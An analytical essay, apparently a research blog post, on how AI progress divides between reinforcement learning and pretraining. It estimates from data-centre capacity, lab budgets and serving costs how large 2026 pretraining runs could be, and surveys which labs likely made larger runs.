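In the chess experiments, when total compute was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, since RL did little for a weak model. As total compute grew, the best share for RL rose from 5 percent to 32 percent for models with 20 million weights. That counts in favour of using more compute for RL than labs did in 2024, although the largest of these RL runs used about a millionth of the compute of a frontier training run.

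One result from Shen and colleagues supports Ord. They also measured how often a model solved a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. RL steadily improved the success rate on the first attempt, but for all but the smallest models it barely changed the success rate over 16, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise it. Part of the gain from RL was therefore something a user could have gotten by running the model several times and checking the answers. But RL did more than that on hard puzzles, where it also raised the probability of correct moves that the model had previously given less than a 5 percent chance. It raised the probability of some wrong moves too.

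Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how predictable RL is without pretraining in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained agents from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and rated them with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 240 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and the trend predicted the results of runs up to 100 times larger. Average game score, the more usual measure, did not extrapolate this way. The team still argues that no scaling law will hold for every RL task, because the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute.

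Other work looks for gains without using more compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds RL compute roughly constant and varies how it is divided among a larger model, more attempts, more updates and better feedback. Ord's estimate of one bit per attempt reflects how little the model learns from each one. More detailed feedback gives it more to learn, but producing that feedback also takes compute.

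### Better models from similar base models

Released models offer a more direct test. Two models with the same pretraining loss have had about equally good pretraining, so any difference between them comes from something else. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer made this comparison in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), using the losses OpenAI had just published and a measure of overall ability.

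The usual measure of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Kaplan used Anthropic's in-house counterpart, AECI. The table below combines the AECI figures listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) with Epoch AI's own scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
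| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI and 18 points higher on ECI. GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, which fits the AI Futures Project's guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had much more pretraining and a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, but gained only about half as much over it as o3 did. The pattern is similar but smaller at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on AECI.

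Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. In the table, most of that gap, 14 to 15.5 points, opened between GPT-4o and o1, when OpenAI changed its method. Epoch AI calls that change a major algorithmic innovation that took little extra training compute. The step from o1 to o3, which used ten times more RL compute, added only 4.4 points on ECI and 6.5 on AECI. GPT-4.5 gained 9 to 10 points over GPT-4o from roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4.

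On those figures, a tenfold increase in RL was worth half to two-thirds as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. This matches the range the commenter on Ord's essay guessed and is well above Ord's one third. I wouldn't put much weight on the new estimate, since it rests on two pairs of models.

OpenAI also raised o3's inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude, so RL doesn't account for all of the improvement over o1. GPT-4.5 benefited from two years of better methods as well as extra compute.

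Anyone can download open-weight models and measure their loss, which allows a broader comparison. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion weights. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, adjusted it for tokenizer differences, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from that loss and its release date.

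At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models over the same period. Progress at fixed loss was therefore 52 percent as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The formula explains 90 percent of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code.

Roughly half of open-weight progress therefore came from something other than a lower pretraining loss. Possible sources include RL, longer chains of thought and better training examples. Some of the gain may also come from stronger models, since open-weight developers can train on reasoning those models wrote, as Nvidia and Microsoft did in 2025. Ivanov is unsure whether the 52 percent estimate applies to the closed frontier labs, and found that looking at a single developer's models could change it considerably,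 though 52 percent stayed within the error bars.

### Faster progress since reasoning models

Results across the field also support this view. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On the three measures that showed a speed-up, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than the others.

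Those three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer and RL works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts the change in ECI's growth in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so either the estimated date is off or something besides reasoning models helped start the change.

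In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that the 2024 speed-up happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when that pace roughly doubled. Each lab's pace doubled once, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later, could explain both doublings. If so, RL gives a lab a single, permanent increase in its rate of progress.

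A faster trend that holds steady is still hard to reconcile with cheap gains running out in late 2025. The best ECI score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, a pace of about 15 points a year. OpenAI's pretraining loss didn't begin to fall faster until early 2026, so a revival of pretraining is less likely to explain this rise than later ones. But four months is a short period, and the Pro version uses extra inference compute. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, a pace of about 10 points a year. Ord had also allowed for at least one more jump from RL, and this could have been it.

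### Gains that need longer outputs

Ord's claim about how RL improves models has held up better than his estimate of the slope. Epoch AI agrees that RL makes harder tasks possible largely because the trained model can make good use of longer outputs, including chains of thought and tool calls. RL let models complete many tasks in METR's tests that they could not have completed before with any amount of inference. But harder tasks tend to take more steps, and the user pays for each step.

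Khatri and colleagues saw the same link in training. When they raised the limit on output length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but eventually reached a higher ceiling. Longer attempts also use more compute for each pass-or-fail result, which makes RL less efficient by Ord's measure even as it improves the model. In the chess experiments, RL taught models to consider more candidate moves, but they looked hardly any further ahead and still struggled with solutions longer than five moves.

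A model could avoid some of this cost by doing more of its reasoning in each forward pass, the single run through the network that produces one token. Epoch AI notes that this ability seems to be growing exponentially. RL doesn't appear to be the cause, and further growth may require larger models.

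## How large a pretraining run a gigawatt cluster allows

A larger pretraining run needs more chips that can work together, or faster ones. Nesov argued before 2026 in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running thread of notes on the forum LessWrong, that the data centres then under construction would allow runs more than ten times the size of GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI also expected growth to resume, predicting in 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though that forecast covered RL as well as pretraining.

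### From chips to FLOP

The compute in a training run is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful training work. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data and for each other, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption.

Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Before 2024 the largest training clusters probably had about 30,000 of them. Four months is about 10.4 million seconds, so a four-month run on such a cluster comes to

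30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.04×10^7 ≈ 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

A cluster of the kind due in 2026 has about 500,000 chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, each 2.5 times as fast:

500,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 × 1.04×10^7 ≈ 5×10^27 FLOP.

The second run is about 42 times larger because it uses about 17 times as many chips, each about 2.5 times as fast. Each Blackwell chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 500,000 of them need about a gigawatt.

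The same formula shows why a run of 10^27 FLOP was so hard in early 2025. It would have taken about 145 days on 200,000 H100s, the minimum that Josh You gave for such a run, compared with 23 days on the gigawatt cluster.

Nesov estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2×10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 in 2024 with about 3×10^26. These are the two runs above set against those estimates:

| Run | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Orders of magnitude above GPT-4 |
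|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 | 1 | 0 |
| 30,000 H100s for four months | 1.2×10^26 | 6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3×10^26 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 500,000 Blackwell chips for four months | 5×10^27 | 250 | 2.4 |

A gigawatt cluster therefore allows a pretraining run with about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4.5's. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about two orders of magnitude more than the last, so such a run would be a little over half a generation beyond GPT-4.5.

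OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and estimates differ. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the formula gives 1.2×10^26 to 5.7×10^26 FLOP, which would make the gigawatt run 9 to 42 times larger. A separate Epoch AI list of models gives only 6.4×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, marked as a low-precision estimate. The higher range is more believable, because the lower figure would be about three times GPT-4's compute, which is hard to reconcile with the tenfold increase between the two models.

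FLOP counts also depend on numerical precision. A chip does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nesov notes that GPT-4.5's FLOP count would double if OpenAI trained it in 8-bit. The comparisons here assume 16-bit arithmetic.

GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception did not persuade Nesov that larger runs were pointless. In the discussion of *How to Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, Nesov put the speed of the largest training systems at about 7×10^18 operations a second in 2022 and 10^20 in 2024, with 10^21 due in 2026 and perhaps 1.2×10^22 in 2028. GPT-4.5 covered only the first of those three increases. Nesov also thought it was very impressive compared with the original GPT-4, and disappointing only compared with newer models that had reasoning training.

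### Memory and text

More compute usually means a larger model, which the lab then has to run for its customers. To run it efficiently, the lab has to fit all the weights in the memory of a group of chips connected by very fast links. At one byte per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights needs 5 terabytes. According to Nesov, Nvidia's older eight-chip servers hold 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, while its 72-chip Blackwell racks hold 14 to 20.

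The 2026 hardware made it practical to sell models sized for the training clusters of 2024. Models sized for the clusters of 2026 would have tens of trillions of weights. In the discussion of *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov thought that until late 2028 or 2029 only Google's seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip that Google designs, could run models that large efficiently. Nesov therefore expected Google and Anthropic to take the next step in scale in late 2026 or early 2027. Those chips reached Anthropic only recently. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the number at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site rising from about 25,000 to about 126,000 on 31 October 2026.

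A 5×10^27 FLOP run also needs a lot of text. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 4 trillion weights on every token would process about 200 trillion tokens. The largest training sets whose size developers had disclosed by late 2024 held 15 to 18 trillion tokens.

One remedy is to train on the same text several times. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) relies on a 2023 experiment in which five passes over a dataset worked nearly as well as five times as much fresh text, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Five passes would cut the requirement to about 40 trillion distinct tokens. A commenter objected that the experiment used datasets of under a trillion tokens, and that much larger collections may already repeat themselves, since a model would learn mostly the same thing from ten thousand descriptions of different churches. Nesov replied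 that the usual scaling laws already include this effect, and that unoriginal text keeps lowering the loss, though the resources needed grow exponentially. Neither had data from a run of the size in question.

### The sites running at the end of 2026

Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its main measure is IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not the cooling. A site's total power is 20 to 50 percent higher. To compare chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

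The table combines Epoch AI's late-November ranking with its record for Lake Mariner. The last column gives the formula's result for each site, again assuming four months at 40 percent utilisation.

| Site | Users | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents | Largest four-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 6.1×10^27 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 3.4×10^27 |
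| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 4.2×10^27 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 3.2×10^27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 636 | 769,000 | 3.2×10^27 |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Anthropic | 210 | 293,000 | 1.2×10^27 |

Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle exceed a gigawatt of IT power, though Abilene's total power probably exceeds a gigawatt once cooling is included. The ranking is approximate because an estimate has about an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

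Nesov had forecast 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene in 2026, enough for a run of about 4×10^27 FLOP. The forecast was close: the site now has about 400,000, and the formula gives 4.2×10^27. But many of the chips arrived late in the year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first of the site's eight buildings to September 2025, the second to December, and the next two to May 2026. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, judging by how long the earlier ones took. A four-month run at Abilene starting in January 2026 would have had only two buildings, enough for about 10^27 FLOP. Nesov has since guessed that 2026 models were trained with about that much compute.

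Anthropic had a large site earlier at New Carlisle, which Amazon built and filled with its own Trainium2 chips. The site reached 910 megawatts in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. That was enough for a four-month run of about 2.8×10^27 FLOP. Trainium2 does less computation per watt than Blackwell, so New Carlisle now uses 26 percent more power than Abilene but has 20 percent less computing speed. A gigawatt therefore allows about 3.3×10^27 FLOP in four months with Trainium2 and about 5.1×10^27 with Abilene's mix of chips.

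Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and is the largest site by either measure. It grew from 239 megawatts in October 2025 to 946 by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which draws partly on the company's stock-market filing. But SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The last column of the table is an upper limit on what one lab could do with a whole site, since labs can also use the chips to run models for customers or carry out RL.

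### Announced capacity

Some announced sites are much larger than these. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 with cooling, so this lease equals about half or more of their total.

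Data centre plans often change before the first chips are running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reviewed Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, in April 2026, when it had seven US sites. OpenAI had already withdrawn from an expansion at Abilene, which Epoch AI now lists under Microsoft. Lordstown, Ohio, which has another site, had banned future data centres. OpenAI had said that Lordstown and a Texas site could together reach 1.5 gigawatts by 2027, but Epoch AI expected one of the two to stay at or below 0.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI also revises its own projections, and on 30 October it cut its forecast for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100 equivalents to 2.3 million.

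Forecasts for sites already well under construction have been more accurate. In late 2025, Epoch AI predicted in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, which it is. Epoch AI also said there that the largest training run of late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents if trends held. A four-month run on that hardware would take about 10^28 FLOP.

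### Why pretraining favours a single site

A lab cannot work out the size of its largest possible pretraining run by adding up the capacity of its data centres. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, explains why in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Each chip processes its own slice of the training text and calculates how the weights should change. It then shares the result with all the other chips, and they all update the model at the same time. If one connection is slow, the other chips sit idle.

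Two distant sites training one model must exchange a correction for every weight after each update. At one byte per correction, that is about 10 terabytes for a model with 10 trillion weights. If updates come every few seconds, the link between the sites would need to carry tens of terabits a second.

RL moves much less data than pretraining. Most of its compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, which any site with spare chips can do independently and send back as text. A 10,000-token attempt takes up about 40 kilobytes, so a million of them come to 40 gigabytes. The sites need a fresh copy of the weights from time to time, but only the chips that update the model have to be tightly connected. A lab with several medium-sized data centres can therefore run large-scale RL on them even if none is big enough for its next pretraining run.

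Microsoft is trying to remove this limit. It could not get enough land and power in one place, so it has linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin with dedicated fibre to let them work on one training job. Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site has had about 450,000 H100 equivalents since April 2026. With Atlanta, the total is 1.2 million, more than at Abilene. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* says the Atlanta site probably provides training compute for OpenAI, so OpenAI may be able to do a run of about 5×10^27 FLOP either at Abilene or across the Fairwater sites.

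Google needs such links more than its rivals do. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, Google had more than a dozen sites, but the largest one operating had only about 310,000 H100 equivalents. One Google site, Goodnight, should reach 2 million by October 2027.

### Why Nesov expects growth to slow

Nesov's argument for much larger runs in 2026 also implies that the next increase will take longer. The compute available for the largest run grew about 14-fold between 2024 and 2026, mostly because the cost of training systems rose about sixfold, from $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 to $22 billion to $35 billion in 2026. The remaining factor of about 2.2 came from getting more compute per dollar.

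These costs leave out most of the buildings and power supply. With those included, Nesov put Abilene at $40 billion to $45 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $31.2 billion. Another sixfold increase would mean a system costing about $150 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline, and a further one would mean about $900 billion in 2030. A company might pay that if AI had become an enormous commercial success by then. Otherwise, spending would level off and compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. At the slower rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

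A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thought this too pessimistic and multiplied growth in chip production (1.3-fold a year) by improvement in the chips (1.2-fold) to get about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov accepted that as plausible, since spending would probably still rise a little, and moved the date to about 2045. Another commenter warned that chips may improve more slowly, because their improvement depends partly on manufacturers spending more on research every year, and that spending may stop growing if sales do.

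Construction so far supports the forecast that growth will slow. Staying on trend would take training systems of about 5 gigawatts in 2028, but the largest site Epoch AI projects for that year, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, is about 2.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that OpenAI's next very large site will have 5.1 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028, about 3.5 times what Colossus 2 has now. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, as it has since August 2024, it would increase elevenfold over two years.

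Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, so its list may omit some that will matter in 2028. Construction on those would have to start soon, though, because Abilene took two years and five months from land clearing to its estimated completion. Linking sites, as Microsoft is doing, could also make up some of the difference.

In autumn 2026, Nesov restated the forecast in terms of model size. The largest practical models went from about 2 trillion weights in 2025 to 20 trillion in 2026. Nesov expects the next tenfold increase to take two years and the one after that four, with each perhaps bringing a similar improvement in ability.

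## What competes with pretraining for the new chips

A lab that uses a site for a pretraining run of 4×10^27 FLOP cannot use it to serve customers, run RL or test new ideas until the run ends. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described this to Transformer as a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. In 2025 the trade-off went against pretraining. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken about half of OpenAI's chips, which Josh You, who did not expect anyone to complete such a run before 2027, called "pretty irresponsible".

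### Where the compute went in 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five labs had access to at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. The table also gives Epoch AI's conclusions about how each lab divided that compute.

| Lab | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Research and training versus serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | About half each |
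| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | No firm estimate |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Most on research and training |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | No firm estimate |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | No firm estimate |

The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because neither company publishes how much of its compute goes to its AI lab. DeepMind's total could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI guesses in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that each lab gets about half of its parent's AI compute. Google rents much of the rest to cloud customers, and Meta uses much of the rest to choose the posts and adverts people see. A company can therefore own far more chips than OpenAI rents and still have fewer for frontier models.

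OpenAI has the clearest record, and inference is taking a growing share of its compute spending. In 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on research and training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. In 2025 it spent $16.3 billion, split about evenly between the two. Inference spending more than quadrupled in a year, while research and training spending less than doubled. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it kept the even split, research and training would get $25 billion.

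### Experiments take most of the research budget

Most of that $25 billion would not go to final training runs either. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their research spending when they went public.

| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
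|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs, including GPT-4.5's, and another $4.5 billion on experiments at various scales, generating training data, basic research and models it never released. Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, has said that labs run so many experiments first because they want to know that the algorithm is right before they commit a large amount of compute to it.

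These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, since chips sit idle more often during experiments. The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of that year.

If OpenAI spent 10 percent of $25 billion on final runs in 2026, the $2.5 billion would buy 1.25 billion H100-hours at $2 each, the typical price in Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. At 40 percent utilisation, those hours would provide about 1.8×10^27 FLOP, or six times Nesov's estimate for GPT-4.5. The same money would also have to cover RL and OpenAI's smaller models, so the largest pretraining run would use less compute than that.

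Filling all of Abilene for four months would cost about $5.9 billion at the same price, or 24 percent of the research budget. MiniMax spent nearly that share on its final runs, so the proportion is conceivable. But it would be a sharp change for OpenAI, which would have to take the money from experiments.

### What other people will pay for the chips

Customers now pay a lab much more for the use of its chips than they did in 2025. In the last quarter of that year, Anthropic earned about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or just over two dollars for each dollar, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). By the third quarter, its compute spending had reached nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

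*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. By May 2026, the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Labs have also become heavy users of their own models. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. This coding helps research, but it takes up chips just as serving paying customers does.

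SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, has chosen to rent much of its computing capacity to rivals. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, probably Blackwells, and the startup Reflection AI pays $150 million a month. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

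SpaceX could complete a pretraining run of about 1.1×10^27 FLOP in four months on 110,000 Blackwell chips, but it would lose $3.7 billion in rent from Google. That is about $4.50 per hour for each H100 equivalent, more than double the price in the OpenAI calculation above.

Long contracts weaken this argument a little. Anthropic has signed infrastructure deals worth $630 billion and cannot cancel about 70 percent of that amount. If demand falls short of the capacity it has reserved, training on the idle chips will cost almost nothing extra.

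The larger weakness is how quickly the labs' total compute has grown. A four-month run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 240,000 H100 equivalents, and one of 5×10^27 needs about 1.2 million. The table compares these chip counts with OpenAI's total compute. The last column assumes that OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026, which is roughly what Epoch AI expected in May.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (projected) |
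|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total, H100 equivalents | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | about 7,000,000 |
| Share needed for 10^27 FLOP | 62 percent | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| Share needed for 5×10^27 FLOP | more than the total | 69 percent | 17 percent |

The training run that You thought irresponsible in 2025 would take a small part of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2026. A run five times larger would take about a sixth, while customers are competing for all of it. Whether the larger run is worthwhile depends partly on whether OpenAI can sell the resulting model.

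### Why a very large model is hard to sell

A model runs efficiently only if its weights fit in one group of closely linked chips, because the chips exchange intermediate results for every token they produce. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, since the next token may use different weights.

A model with 10 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 10 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and a standard server links eight of them, for 0.64 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill 16 servers joined by much slower cables. A Blackwell rack links 72 chips with about 14 terabytes of fast memory in total, so the model fits in one rack with about 4 terabytes to spare.

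The spare memory determines how many people can use the rack at once. For each conversation, the chips store intermediate results for all the earlier text so they don't have to recompute them for every new token. Suppose this takes 20 gigabytes per conversation.

| Model | Conversations at once, 14-terabyte rack | Conversations at once, 20-terabyte rack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion weights | 600 | 900 |
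| 10 trillion weights | 200 | 500 |

On the smaller rack, the 10-trillion-weight model handles a third as many conversations as the small model, and each token takes about five times as much arithmetic if both models use the same fraction of their weights. In practice, a larger model usually stores more per conversation, so the difference in how many conversations fit is even greater. The 400,000 chips at Abilene would make up about 5,600 racks. With 14 terabytes each, those racks could hold 3.3 million conversations at once with the small model or 1.1 million with the large one, while OpenAI has around a billion users.

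The newer rack narrows the difference from three times to less than two, so a lab has good reason to delay a very large model until it has enough new racks. Overheating reportedly held up many Blackwell racks for months in early 2025, after cloud companies had received them. A lab that finishes a large model before the racks are ready has to limit its use or charge a lot for it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. A lab with fewer customers needs fewer racks, so it can offer the same model to all its customers sooner.

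Spreading a model over many servers can get around the memory limit. DeepSeek served its V3 model from groups of 320 chips in 40 servers, with 25.6 terabytes of memory in total, even though the weights would have fitted in one or two servers. Good engineering can therefore make up for some of the speed lost to slower links between servers, though a model 15 times the size would send more data across them.

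New systems are also improving faster at serving models than in raw computing speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth, which is for AI agents, with 2.6× growth in raw computing speed. Faster serving makes large models more practical to sell, but it also means a lab gives up more when it uses its newest racks for pretraining, which depends more on raw speed.

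### Reinforcement learning on a large model

RL runs into the same limit before the model has any customers, because most of the work is inference on the model being trained. Chips run inference less efficiently than pretraining. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that the Chinese labs' chips reached 15 to 35 percent of top speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in RL. At the midpoints of these ranges, one FLOP of RL takes a chip twice as long as one FLOP of pretraining.

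Speed matters as well as cost. Suppose each attempt runs to 100,000 tokens and the lab updates the weights after each round of attempts. At 50 tokens a second, a round takes 33 minutes, and the lab can fit about 5,200 rounds into four months. If a larger model on older servers generates only 10 tokens a second, a round takes almost three hours, and the lab can fit only about 1,000. The lab can run more attempts in parallel or overlap the rounds, but it gets fewer chances to build on what the model has learned.

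A lab can still run RL in its smaller data centres, but if the model is very large, those data centres need the new racks too. Scaling up pretraining therefore also makes the RL that follows more expensive.

### Training a large model to teach smaller ones

A lab can avoid much of the serving problem by not selling its largest model widely. It pretrains the large model once, distills it into a smaller one, and sells that instead. Because a lab pays for inference at every use, moving most use to the smaller model can save far more than the extra training costs.

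In the simplest version, the large model (the teacher) writes answers and worked solutions, the lab throws out the bad ones, and the smaller model (the student) trains on the rest. A lab that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than ordinary text, which might show that "kettle" came after "She put the" but not how likely "book" and "baby" were.

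Generating text with the teacher takes little compute compared with training it. Each token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. If a teacher uses 4 trillion weights per token and writes a trillion tokens, that takes 8×10^24 FLOP, less than 0.2 percent of a 5×10^27 FLOP pretraining run. Even if the chips run at a tenth of their pretraining efficiency, the share stays under 2 percent. No customers are waiting for the output, so the teacher can run slowly on whatever chips are free.

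In 2025, Meta trained a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s. It never released Behemoth but used it as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 Maverick. Meta was still trying to catch up with the leading labs a year later, so having a large teacher does not guarantee that the smaller model will be strong.

Companies can also distill their competitors' models, which makes a large pretraining run less attractive to the company that pays for it. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, as Denain and Wu would expect from a company that can copy what works and skip some experiments. Z.ai also trails the leaders but doesn't fit the pattern, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question. A lab can protect its teacher model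 by keeping it private, but then it earns nothing from the model directly.

The student learns only part of what the teacher can do. It has fewer weights to store knowledge and, as Epoch AI warned, may be brittle on real work. The teacher also needs its own RL before it can write good long solutions, so the lab still has to generate many tokens with the large model, preferably on the newest racks.

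## Which labs made larger pretraining runs in 2026

Despite these costs, OpenAI ended 2026 with a much better base model than any it had trained before, and Anthropic very probably trained its largest yet. The evidence for Google and SpaceXAI is weaker. Estimates of the compute used in these runs are mostly guesswork. The labs have made some statements, and analysts who sell research have published estimates without always giving their sources. Nearly all the figures for model size come from leaks and posts on X.

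### The claim that OpenAI had stopped

In November 2025, Patel, Xie, Nishball and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI, wrote that since GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run that it then deployed broadly as a new frontier model. Their article, *TPUv7*, is about Google's AI chips and makes this often-repeated claim in passing, using OpenAI as a contrast to show how hard pretraining is.

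OpenAI completed a very large pretraining run during the 18 months the claim covers and released the result as GPT-4.5, but within two months it announced that it would withdraw the model from the API. A critic could still defend the claim by calling that run unsuccessful or saying that OpenAI never deployed the model broadly.

Later versions of the claim went further. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an August 2026 article on a Chinese financial news site, attributes to SemiAnalysis the view that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use base models from the GPT-4o era, but adds that OpenAI has never confirmed this. A day later, 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026) stated without that caveat that every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5 used a GPT-4o-era base.

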